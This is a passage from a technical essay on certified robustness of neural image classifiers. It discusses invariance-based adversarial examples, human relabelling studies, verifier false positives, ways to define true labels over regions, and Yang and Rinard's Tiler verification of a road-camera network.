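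These numbers are close to what the two-sided result implies. People relabelled 37% of the algorithm's images, so a network that never changed its prediction would agree with them on the other 63%. The same subtraction gives 12% for the hand-made images. The scores therefore depend more on the radius than on this particular network, and any other classifier equally stable at 0.4 would do about as badly. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof behind the 87% is mathematically correct, but they object to reading it as 87% accuracy under attack.

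They also compared networks without certificates, using only the images that people had relabelled (21 at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4).

| Network | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, a defence for digits | 0% | 8% |

The network with ordinary training did best, but it still missed about half or more of the changes, and standard attacks at these radii reduced its accuracy to zero. Tramèr and colleagues then trained a series of networks against increasingly large changes. The larger the change a network was trained to ignore, the less often its labels matched people's labels for the altered digits. Even networks trained for changes below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one. With so few images, the individual percentages are rough, but the direction was the same in every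 comparison.

### Features that are too robust

A network can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still score 87% on a test set. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, whose digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Images halfway between two digits hardly occur in it, and perhaps would not occur even if it were infinitely large, so neither training nor testing penalises a network for getting them wrong.

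In such a dataset, a network can rely on what they call overly robust features, which predict the label well and are very hard to change but do not determine whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than one half. This count is presumably a poor predictor of 8s in handwriting generally, but in this dataset it predicts them fairly well and survives changes of 0.4 per pixel.

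They prove that this can happen with an artificial task. (The version here leaves out a small amount of label noise.) Each input has a hidden class z, which is −1 or +1, and two features that matter:

- x₁ = z/2, and its sign is the true label.
- x₂ is −1 or +1. In the world at large it matches z barely more than half the time, but in the cleaned-up dataset it matches z about 99% of the time.

A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ has a certified accuracy of about 99% on the dataset at a radius of 0.99, because no change smaller than 1 can flip that sign. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ is right every time, but a change of just over 0.5 flips its prediction, correctly, because the true class changes too. Its certified accuracy at the same radius is therefore zero. On the standard measure, a classifier that uses the wrong feature scores far higher than a perfect one. An attacker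 who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can make the x₂ classifier wrong on every input, by moving x₁ across zero when x₂ matches the true class and leaving x₁ unchanged when it does not.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, gives a geometric example. The task is to say which of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point with 500 coordinates lies on. A classifier that measures length but ignores ten of the coordinates gets nearly 100% accuracy on a finite test set. If a point on the inner sphere has zeros in all ten ignored coordinates, changing one of them to 0.83 increases its length to √(1 + 0.69) = 1.3. The point is now on the outer sphere, but the classifier's output has not changed. One could prove that the prediction is constant along that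 coordinate for any distance. The certified region would be a line instead of a ball, and the certificate would be valid on both sides of the true boundary.

Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a digit classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. This makes it very robust, because the conversion removes most small changes. But the conversion also removes strokes drawn in grey just below the threshold, so an image that people read as one digit can become identical to an image of another.

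If this explanation is right, it may help to randomly vary features that should not matter during training, so that the network cannot rely on them. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits before adding the adversarial change. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits and were harder to make robust at large radii. Both effects fit the explanation. But networks trained this way against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network, and the experiment does not identify which features the 87% classifier actually used.

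### Is a radius of 0.4 unusually large?

A defender of certification could answer that labels should not be expected to hold at a radius of 0.4. At that radius, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast. At 0.5, every image can become the same uniform grey. Every certified region would then contain that grey image, so all certified images would have to receive the same prediction.

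This objection is partly valid. Fewer labels changed at a radius of 0.3, although people still relabelled 21% of the algorithm's images and 26% of the hand-made ones. Radii for colour photographs are much smaller. A common choice on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03 per pixel, and Ghiasi and colleagues' earlier experiments on bound propagation used networks trained for this radius.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked how people classify images perturbed by up to 8/255. They trained a large network that kept 73.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave its original label,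 or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images, or 28%, were invalid.

Of these invalid images, 39% were "deceptive", meaning that most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. An image labelled "horse" might now look like some other animal. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object. So for roughly 280 of the 10,000 test images, the attack found an image of an apparently different class within 8/255 of the original. A network that classified such an original correctly and had a certificate at 8/255 would have to misclassify the altered version.

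The network in this study had no certificates, and its predictions on the deceptive images changed as people's answers did. The benchmark still counted each change as a failure because it compares the prediction with the original label. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed all 727 invalid images from the test set, the network's accuracy under attack rose from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The 2.8% could be too low or too high. The attack was designed to fool one network, not to find images that would change people's minds, so a dedicated search might find more. But some of the originals were already hard to label. Judging from the figures, the three people correctly labelled only about 89% of the same images before the attack and 64% afterwards, so the attack may have had little to do with a few of the invalid images. The panel was also small and not quite independent, since all three evaluators came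 from the research team.

Neither study gives evidence that true labels change within the smaller radii certified for ordinary photographs. The certified radii for CIFAR-10 in the first section's table go up to a Euclidean distance of 0.42, whereas a change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image adds up to about 1.7. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues show a goldfinch replaced by a pineapple at a Euclidean distance of 19, far beyond the radius of 1 in the same table, but they point out that covering up a small object takes only a small change. Crossings are common at the largest radii for digits and affect at least a few per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, but they have not been measured at the smallest radii in use.

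Measuring them requires searching for large changes that leave the prediction the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary attack. The algorithm for digits compares images pixel by pixel, and such comparisons mean little for photographs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a more general method that follows the network's gradients, with the network's own correct prediction as the target. The paper calls it an open question whether training against small changes helps against this kind of attack.

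### Who labelled the altered digits

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) later reported that the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues did not label its altered digits correctly. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues needed labels to train networks on these images, so they asked ten people to label 500 of them and used the most common answer for each. Further training with the algorithm's labels reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on normal digits from 99.9% to 7.9%, while the same training with human labels left it at 95.0%.

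This is a good reason not to trust the algorithm's labels, but it does not affect the 63% and 12% figures, which are based on the judgements of 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues had themselves reported that most of the algorithm's per-pixel alterations did not change which class people saw.

Rauter and colleagues also reproduced the trade-off with a network of their own, using the hand-made digits from the earlier study as a test.

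| Training | Accuracy under ordinary attack | Agreement with people on hand-made digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial, at 0.3 per pixel | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, with 500 altered digits added | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adding altered digits with human labels to the training data recovered part of the lost agreement but reduced robustness somewhat. The results fluctuated during training, and none of these networks had certificates. Still, the improvement came from showing the networks where the true labels change, which ordinary adversarial training does not do.

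### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

When a verifier cannot certify a region, it can often produce a counterexample, which is an input inside the region with a different prediction from the original input. If that prediction is correct, the counterexample does not reveal a mistake.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with the verifier α,β-CROWN in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert, who may accept more than one label for an image, would accept the network's new label for it. One example is a 0 that also resembles a 6, for which the verifier reports a slightly altered version that the network classifies as a 6.

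Afzal and colleagues tested three networks on handwritten digits, with changes of 0.03 and 0.05 per pixel, and three on CIFAR-10, with changes of 0.03. Because people could not inspect thousands of counterexamples, the researchers used other networks in place of a human expert, nine for digits and thirteen for CIFAR-10. They counted a label as acceptable if about 30% of those networks predicted it. They then checked the results by hand for one network from each dataset.

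| Dataset | False positives according to the other networks | False positives by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6.9% | 12.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.95% | about 5.65% |

The paper presents the middle column as results for each dataset, but the figures match the counts for only one network at one radius. The counts across all the networks give 5.7% for digits and 3.4% for CIFAR-10. The hand-checked figure for digits also looks slightly too high. People reclassified 13 of the 48 reported false positives as real mistakes and 44 of the 647 reported mistakes as false positives. That leaves 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%, which agrees with the paper's statement that 88.63% of the counterexamples were genuine.

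By either figure, the group of networks used in place of an expert missed many cases that a person would have accepted. Such a group can make the same mistakes as the network under test, so it is a doubtful source of true labels.

These false positives probably differ in kind from the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues. A change of 0.03 is far too small to redraw a digit, so most of the originals were presumably ambiguous already. The counterexamples show that the network moved from one acceptable answer to another, not that a clear 0 had become a clear 6.

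An acceptable counterexample does not show that the network is reliable in that region either, because other points there may be real mistakes. Afzal and colleagues tested this on the digit network they had checked by hand, at the same radius of 0.03. They reran the verifier, setting it to ignore any label that the other networks' outputs marked as acceptable for the original image. By their hand count, false positives fell to 3.22% of the counterexamples. But the number of images with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682, and the number with a certificate rose only from 294 to 307. Nearly every image for which the verifier had first found a harmless change of label also had a harmful one that it could find.

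## What a true label for a whole region would have to be

Afzal and colleagues could dismiss some counterexamples as harmless because they had a list of acceptable labels for each image. Proving that a network is correct over a whole certified region requires a "region label", a similar list for every point in the region. A dataset labels only the centre, so the labels for the other points have to come from somewhere else.

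### The parts of a region label

Verifiers already accept requirements in a form that could express correctness. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as one condition on the input and one on the output. The verifier must show that every input meeting the first condition produces an output meeting the second. For a robustness certificate, the input condition is "within r of x" and the output condition is "the class the network gives x". A proof of correctness needs an output condition that comes from the task instead of from the network.

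A region label therefore has to state the region B and, for each point x′ in B, the set T(x′) of permitted outputs. The network is correct over B if

f(x′) is in T(x′) for every x′ in B.

We also need reason to believe that T is right, because a verifier doesn't check it. If T is wrong, the verifier can produce a valid proof that the network meets the wrong requirement.

In the simplest case, T(x′) contains the same single label for every x′ in B, which is label constancy with a known label. For an ambiguous image, T(x′) may contain several labels.

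For a numerical output, T(x′) is a range. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a traffic sign, and an error of up to 1 metre is acceptable. The error at x′ satisfies

|f(x′) − c(x′)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − c(x)| + |c(x) − c(x′)|.

A certificate might guarantee that the estimate stays within 0.3 metres of its value at the centre of the region B, and a measurement at the centre might show an error of 0.4 metres. Neither limits how far the true distance varies across B. If we know from another source that the true distance stays within 0.2 metres of its value at the centre, the error is at most 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9 metres everywhere in B.

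Some inputs have no right answer, such as those in the "garbage class" of Tramèr and colleagues. Their definition of an invariance adversarial example excludes these inputs, so any prediction is acceptable for them. A car developer might prefer to accept only "abstain". Whoever labels a region has to specify which rule applies.

### One sign, three kinds of change

Consider a clear photograph of a 30 speed-limit sign, and three ways in which the image might change.

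| Change | Region | Permitted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 2/255 per pixel | A small ball around the photograph | "30" |
| Blur, from none to severe | The photograph at every level of blur | "30" while the digits are readable, then "30", "80" or "abstain" |
| A sticker of fixed size | The photograph with the sticker in every position | "30" if the sticker covers the rim, perhaps only "abstain" if it covers the 3 |

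For the noise, one label for the whole ball is reasonable, because a change of two brightness levels cannot redraw a digit.

When the region covers blurred versions of a sign, the permitted outputs change within it, because a badly blurred 30 can look the same as an 80. A ball is also the wrong shape for this region. A 3 and an 8 differ by only a few strokes, so a ball large enough to include the blurred 30 might also include a sharp 80.

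A sticker that is harmless on the sign's rim may make the sign unreadable if it is placed over the first digit, even though it covers the same number of pixels in both places. The size of the change therefore does not determine whether the original label is still correct.

### Distances between classes

The usual argument that the true label stays constant within a small ball is that images of different classes lie far apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this separation on four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They call data r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. For every training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value.

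| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. In every dataset, r is larger than the usual attack radius.

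Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on r-separated data, where examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A real example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier gives it the same label.

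Separation can also justify one label for a whole region if the right answer for a damaged image is the label of the undamaged original. If a damaged image were less than r from two possible originals of different classes, those originals would be less than 2r apart, which separation rules out. All possible originals less than r from the damaged image therefore have the same class, provided that separation holds for every possible original and not only those in the dataset.

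The argument fails if the altered image counts as an input with its own answer. The digits have an r of about 0.37, but when Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by at most 0.3 per pixel, people gave some of them new labels. This does not contradict the measurements, because the altered digits were not in the dataset. Similarly, Bartoldson and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by at most 0.031, less than a third of the r in the table, and some seemed to change class.

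Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the full distribution of images. Adding images to a dataset can reduce the smallest distance between classes but not increase it, so the measured value is an upper bound on the distance in the full distribution. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) less cautiously presents separation as a property of real image datasets and relies on it to label small regions. But it also states that evidence of robustness cannot directly support a claim of reliability unless the calculation includes the true label.

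Other kinds of data may not be separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) tested 13 tabular datasets. Five contained examples with nearly identical features but different labels, and in the worst case only 68% of examples were separated. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even in separated data, an example can be closer to a member of another class than to any other member of its own. The nearest labelled example is then a poor guide to a new input's label.

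### Groups of examples with the same label

A region label might be more convincing if it rested on many examples instead of one. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) repeatedly splits the labelled data into groups of nearby examples until each group contains only one label. Each group then defines a ball around its average point. The ball's radius is the examples' average distance from that point, which keeps the ball away from the edges of the group.

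Their main hypothesis is that every input in the ball has the group's label as its true label. A verifier then checks that no other label outscores that label anywhere in the ball. The label in this check comes from the data, unlike in an ordinary robustness certificate.

They tried this on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network takes five inputs, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and chooses among five turning advisories. They sorted about 2.66 million labelled inputs into groups, 7,100 of which had more than one member, and ran the verifier on the 40 densest. It proved 18 safe, and experts on the system confirmed these. In six others it found inputs where a different advisory scored higher. On handwritten digits, it could not prove any of the ten densest groups completely safe.

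The ACAS Xu proofs cover less than these counts suggest. Gopinath and colleagues formed the groups with Euclidean distance, but their verifier could only measure distance as the sum of the changes to each coordinate. They note that a proof therefore applies to only part of the ball. In five dimensions, that part is about 5% of the ball's volume.

The hypothesis can fail because a ball extends in every direction, while the examples may lie in only a few. Suppose a group consists of the points (−1, 0) and (1, 0), both labelled A. Its ball has centre (0, 0) and radius 1, so it contains (0, 1), which is not close to either example. If the true label changes to B above a height of 0.5, the label A is wrong for the part of the ball above that height. An image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves many more directions without examples.

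Gopinath and colleagues list this danger as "invalid safety regions", where the network gives the same label as the group but that label is wrong for some inputs. But they also write that their hypothesis about true labels follows once the verifier has proved that the network returns the group's label throughout the ball. It does not follow, because the verifier examined only the network.

### What people can still recognise

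For vision tasks, people are the obvious authority on what an altered image shows. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that a change to an image should not affect the network's decision if it does not affect a person's.

They turn this into two requirements. "Prediction-preservation" compares the network's predictions before and after the change, while "correctness-preservation" compares its accuracy before and after, which only the true labels make possible.

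To find out how much change people tolerate, they showed about 2,000 participants photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each one contained a car. They measured the visible damage from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), using a formula designed to match human judgements of image quality. The limits below are where people's performance on ImageNet photographs fell significantly.

| Change | Limit for correctness | Limit for the same prediction |
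|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Lower or higher contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The damage scale is meant to be comparable across kinds of change, yet the limit for blur is twice the limit for colour jitter. Pixel distance matches human vision less well, so a single radius in pixel distance is even less likely to suit every kind of change. The limits also depend on the images. For frost, the limit for correctness was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

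These limits describe averages, so they do not give a label for every image below them. In the contrast row, people's accuracy held steady up to 0.77, but their answers began to change at 0.28, presumably because some answers became wrong while others became right.

The correctness requirement also concerns only average accuracy, which must be at least as high on the changed images as on the originals. In one of the paper's examples, a network meets this requirement even though it classifies only one of three photographs correctly and is right on only a third of the versions with altered brightness.

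Hu and colleagues tested 13 networks on samples of altered images, so a pass would have been statistical evidence, not proof for a whole region. None passed with 95% confidence, although all were more than 99% accurate on the original photographs. The experiment also does not cover the sticker on the speed-limit sign, because none of its eight kinds of change hides part of the image, and recognising a car is easier than reading a digit. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the human data to 14 kinds of change and found that some affect people in similar ways, so the experiment may not need to be repeated for every kind.

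### Several permitted labels

A set of permitted labels suits images that people could reasonably classify in more than one way. Afzal and colleagues modify the definition of robustness accordingly. If E(x) is the set of acceptable labels for the original image x, they require

f(x) to be in E(x), and f(x′) to be in E(x) for every x′ in the region.

For a digit that could be a 0 or a 6, the network is allowed to switch between these two answers but not to answer 8. If E(x) contains the right answers for the whole region, this property establishes correctness without a separate check at the centre.

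The weakness is that E(x) depends only on the centre, so the property still accepts "0" even if moving away from the ambiguous digit produces an image that is clearly a 6. An expert or a substitute must also supply the set, and other networks proved to be unreliable substitutes in the experiments.

Leino and Fredrikson instead ask an expert to list in advance, for all images, sets of classes that may be confused with each other. Their "affinity robustness" requires that, for some k, the network's k highest-scoring classes stay the same throughout the region and all belong to the same one of these sets. Their example is the satellite dataset from the first section, where a small patch may not show whether a line is a river or a highway. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141 rose from 74.9% to 79.8% when highways and rivers could share a set with each other and with any one other class. It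 reached 81.9% when two kinds of farmland could also share a set. Part of this gain comes from easier scoring, because an image now counts toward certified accuracy if its reference label is anywhere in the certified set.

A network can satisfy either definition and fail the other. Suppose the permitted set for an image is {0, 6}, and the network confidently answers 3 everywhere in the region. It fails the property of Afzal and colleagues, but it satisfies affinity robustness if 3 belongs to any of the expert's sets, because that definition does not refer to the true label. Now suppose the network ranks 0 first and 6 second at the centre, but 6 first and 8 second at another point. It satisfies the property of Afzal and colleagues at both points. It fails affinity robustness if {0, 6} is the only set containing either class, because both its top class and its top two classes change.

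An understandable mistake can still be unacceptable. A blurred 30 speed limit sign may look like an 80, but a car that reads it as 80 could speed up dangerously. A car that makes the reverse mistake would probably just travel slowly. A set of allowed labels based on appearance treats the two mistakes alike. Gopinath and colleagues give an example based on consequences, in which a network must never mistake a green traffic light for a red one or the reverse, but mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable.

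### An assumed family of true functions

All of these sources rely on judgements or measurements that might not hold between the examples. Learning theory provides a way to prove the true labels of new points, but the proof requires an assumption about the function that produces the labels.

In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) assume that the true labelling function belongs to a known family and that at most b training labels are wrong. They then look for a small set of training examples such that every function in the family that disagrees with at most b of their labels gives the new input x the label y. If both assumptions hold, y must be the true label of x. They call such a set a certificate. Unlike a robustness certificate, it concerns the true label and does not involve a network.

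Suppose the family consists of linear classifiers, every training label is right, and the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) are all positive. The point (1, 1) lies inside the triangle they form, since

(1, 1) = ½ (0, 0) + ¼ (4, 0) + ¼ (0, 4).

A linear classifier's score at (1, 1) is the same weighted average of its scores at the corners. Those scores are all positive, so the score at (1, 1) is positive too. The three examples therefore prove that point's label, and in d dimensions, d + 1 examples are enough for any point inside the shape they form.

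If one training label might be wrong, a single triangle containing (1, 1) is no longer enough, but two triangles with no corners in common are enough if both contain it. A linear classifier that labeled (1, 1) negative would have to misclassify at least one corner of each triangle, making at least two mistakes.

The same reasoning applies to whole regions. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) consider every function in the family that fits the training data and find where all of them agree. If a ball lies inside that area and has one agreed label, that label is the true one throughout the ball. In the triangle, the edge nearest to (1, 1) is 1 away, so the true label is positive everywhere within that distance. A network that predicts "positive" at (1, 1) with a certified radius of 1 is therefore provably correct over the whole ball. Balcan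 and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumptions, no method can guarantee a larger radius than theirs.

Of the five sources, only this one supplies both missing premises by proof, but the proof assumes that the true function is linear. If the true function labels a small patch around (1, 1) negative, it is not linear and the conclusion is false. The three training labels would be the same in that case, so they could not reveal that the assumption was wrong.

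A broader family of functions is more likely to contain the true labelling, but fewer labels can be proved from it. If the family contains every possible function, the training data determine only the labels of the training examples. For photographs, it is hard to find a family that is certain to contain the true labelling but still narrow enough for the training data to determine the labels of new images.

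The proofs can also be long. Suppose exactly one of n items is positive and someone has checked that n − 1 are negative. The last must be positive, but Blum and colleagues show that proving this takes all n − 1 examples.

### The circularity objection

There is a more general argument that no source of region labels could ever be good enough. It runs as follows:

1. Proving that a network is correct around any new input requires the true labels in a region around that input.
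2. The region contains the input itself, so whoever has those labels already knows the right answer for it.
3. A source that could do this for every input would therefore solve the whole classification task.
4. People train networks because they have no such solution.
5. So a general proof of correctness is either impossible or unnecessary.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a car that has to brake for stop signs. A formal statement of this requirement would have to describe every possible stop sign in pixels. Anyone who could write that description could build a detector from it, and "machine learning would not be necessary in the first place".

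One way to keep a small ball from crossing a true class boundary would be to find a better measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues study one version of this, a distance aligned with the oracle, under which every input is closer to all inputs with its own true label than to any input with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

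An aligned distance is enough to build a perfect classifier from one correctly labelled example of each class, which means ten images for handwritten digits. The classifier gives each new image the label of the nearest example. That label must be correct, because the distance puts every member of the image's class closer to it than any member of another class. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

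The lemma is correct, but alignment is a much stronger condition than certification requires. On the earlier number line, where the true label changes at 0, ordinary distance is not aligned, because −0.1 is closer to 0.1 than to −0.9. But the true label is constant within 0.1 of −0.1, and certification requires only a safe radius like this one. The lemma does not rule out finding such radii.

The objection would apply again if someone had a complete map of safe radii, giving the distance from every point on the line to the nearest change in the true label. One labelled example at −0.5 would then determine the label of every point less than 0.5 away, including −0.9. The safe radius at −0.9 is 0.9, which would determine the labels down to −1.8, and repeating this step would eventually label every negative number. One more example on the other side would label the positive numbers in the same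 way. The procedure also works in higher dimensions, with one labelled example for each connected area of a class.

### Where partial knowledge is enough

The objection holds against a source that labels every region correctly, quickly enough and with few enough resources to replace the network. A source that doesn't meet all of these conditions can still be useful.

A source of true labels can be too slow or expensive to replace the network but good enough to check it. A car couldn't consult a panel of people at every sign, but developers could ask a panel about selected regions before releasing the network. The resulting proofs would cover only those regions, not every image the camera later records. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that verifiers ideally aim to cover all "relevant" balls, but that these have no formal definition, so researchers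 often use the balls around test images. If the test images are a fair sample of future ones, the results support a statistical estimate for new inputs.

A region label can also rule out some answers without naming the right one. "This light is not red" is easier to justify for a whole region than "this light is green", and a proof that the network never answers "red" in that region excludes the most serious mistake.

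Xie and colleagues propose another partial solution, which is to let a second network stand in for the missing description. They train a network g to recognise stop signs and then verify the following property of the network f that controls the car:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

They built a verifier for such properties and tested it on networks for German traffic signs and handwritten digits. The usefulness of such a property depends on the accuracy of g. If g misses a stop sign, the property does not constrain f on that image, and a proof can succeed even though the car would drive on. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different design, to make shared mistakes less likely. The proof still compares one network with another, as the experiments of Afzal and colleagues did, so it establishes that the two are consistent, not that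 either is correct.

A true label can also come from generating the image instead of looking at it. Computing an image of a known sign can be much easier than recognising a sign from its pixels. Someone who starts with a 30 sign, places it 20 metres from a camera and computes the resulting image knows the true label without classifying anything. If they vary the distance from 15 to 25 metres, they know the label and the distance for every image in that range. This requires an accurate model of the sign, the camera and the light.

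## Checking a network against truth computed from a model of the world

In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) bounded the error of a network that estimates a camera's position from an image. Their proof covers every image that a simulated camera could take, with each image computed from a known camera position. They call this the first verification that a network's output is correct, within a stated tolerance, for every input of interest.

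### States, images and true values

Their specification has three parts:

- The **state space** S contains every situation the proof should cover, such as every position of a camera above a stretch of road.
- The **observation process** g gives the set of inputs that each state s can produce, such as the images a camera could take from that position.
- The **truth function** λ gives the right answer λ(s) for each state.

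An input is feasible if at least one state can produce it. Its correct answers are the values λ(s) for every state s that can produce it, and the network's error is the distance from its output to the farthest correct answer. If a camera would take the same image at 2 metres and at 6 metres, the best possible estimate is 4 metres, with an error of 2 metres. This definition covers ambiguous inputs, which the equivalence proved earlier had to exclude.

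The three parts determine the right answers for all feasible images without anyone having to list or recognise the images, which avoids the circularity objection.

### The five steps of Tiler

Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, works as follows:

1. Divide the state space into small pieces. The images that one piece can produce form a "tile".
2. For each piece, find a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the true value.
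3. Enclose the tile in a box, which gives a range for every pixel. Verifiers can handle a box but usually not the tile itself, which may have a complicated shape.
4. Use a verifier to find limits l′ and u′ on the network's output over the whole box.
5. Calculate the error bound for the tile, max(u′ − l, u − l′).

Suppose the true offset in one tile lies between 10.0 and 10.1, and the network's output lies between 9.4 and 10.9. The network can overestimate by at most 10.9 − 10.0 = 0.9 and underestimate by at most 10.1 − 9.4 = 0.7, so its error is at most 0.9. A robustness certificate for the same box would give only the output limits, 9.4 and 10.9, and would be just as valid if the true offset were 20.

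The bound is sound under four conditions. The tiles must cover all feasible images. For each image and each of its right answers, some tile must contain the image and have limits that include that answer. Every box must contain its whole tile, and the verifier's output limits must hold throughout the box. Limits that are wider than necessary make the bound looser but not false.

For any feasible image and any state that could have produced it, the true value lies between l and u for some tile that contains the image. The image also lies in that tile's box, so the network's output lies between l′ and u′. The output and the true value therefore differ by at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′. The largest of these bounds over all tiles limits the error on every feasible image.

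Even a perfect network does not get a bound of zero. In the example, its outputs would range from 10.0 to 10.1, and the bound would be 0.1, because Tiler compares the two ranges without tracking which output belongs to which position.

For classification, step 2 gives the set of true classes that occur in the piece, and step 4 gives a range for each class's score. The error bound is 0 if the set contains a single class and that class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score. Otherwise the bound is 1, which means the check has proved nothing about the piece.

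The single-class condition is label constancy, which the truth function establishes here. The condition on the scores then shows that the network predicts that class everywhere in the box, so the centre needs no separate check. A piece that contains states of two classes always gets a 1, but smaller pieces can narrow the unproved strip along a true class boundary. If boxes with different true classes overlap, they cannot both get a 0.

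### The road-camera study

Yang and Rinard tested the numerical version on a simulated straight road with a centre line and two side lines under a black sky. The camera's height is fixed, and only its sideways offset from the centre line and its viewing angle vary. The offset ranges from −40 to 40 units, where a unit is roughly 5 centimetres, and the angle ranges from −60 to 60 degrees. They trained a small convolutional network to estimate the offset and angle, using 130,000 greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels.

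They divided the state space into 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 cells, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. The box for a cell, which holds the range of brightness possible for each pixel, is easy to compute because the road's brightness changes only from side to side. For each pixel, the program finds the leftmost and rightmost points of the road that the pixel could show from anywhere in the cell, and then the darkest and brightest road surface between them.

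An exact solver then solved four optimisation problems per tile to find the lowest and highest possible outputs for the offset and for the angle. This took about 15 hours on 40 processors. To see how tight the bounds were, Yang and Rinard also measured the network's error at sample positions in every cell.

| | Range of true values | Proved limit on the error | Largest error found by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
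| Offset (units) | 80 | 12.66 (15.8% of the range) | 9.12 (11.4%) |
| Angle (degrees) | 120 | 7.13 (5.9%) | 4.08 (3.4%) |

The network's largest offset error is therefore between 9.12 and 12.66 units, or about 46 to 63 centimetres. Sampling alone could not have ruled out an error of 30 units at some untested position. A better verifier could not bring the upper limit below 9.12 units, because the network does make an error that large.

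The limits are much lower across most of the state space, with the offset error provably below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres, on 99% of it. The proved limit exceeds the largest sampled error by less than 1.41 units for the offset and 1.9 degrees for the angle, also on 99% of the state space. In most regions with high limits, the network itself is inaccurate.

Yang and Rinard conclude that they verified the network's correctness "with these tolerances". But the calculation produced these tolerances, and nobody had set them in advance as a requirement. Whether an error of up to 63 centimetres is acceptable depends on what the estimate is for.

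Smaller tiles gave tighter bounds, because both the range of true values and the unused space in each box shrink. Total solving time was lowest for cells of about 0.2. Smaller cells created more problems to solve, while larger cells made each problem harder because more of the network's ReLU units could be either on or off within a box.

### What the road proof does not cover

The number of tiles multiplies with every new state variable. If Yang and Rinard also let the camera's height vary and divided it into 100 steps, there would be 96 million tiles. At the same speed, the calculation would take about two months on the same processors. A street scene has far more variables, including the weather, the light and every other vehicle.

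The proof also applies only to images from the idealised camera, so it does not cover a real photograph with a shadow across the road. The specification could in principle include sensor noise by allowing each state to produce many images, but in the road study each position produces exactly one.

A user who receives an image cannot easily tell whether the proof applies to it, because Yang and Rinard know of no practical test for whether an image is feasible in their case study. The user can easily check whether the image lies in one of the boxes. If it does, the network's output for it is close to a provably accurate output for a feasible image in the same box, but the user's image may not itself correspond to any camera position. Real photographs would nearly always fall outside every box, because the upper half of every simulated image is black sky and a single lit pixel there is enough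 to exclude a photograph.

### Landing on a simulated runway

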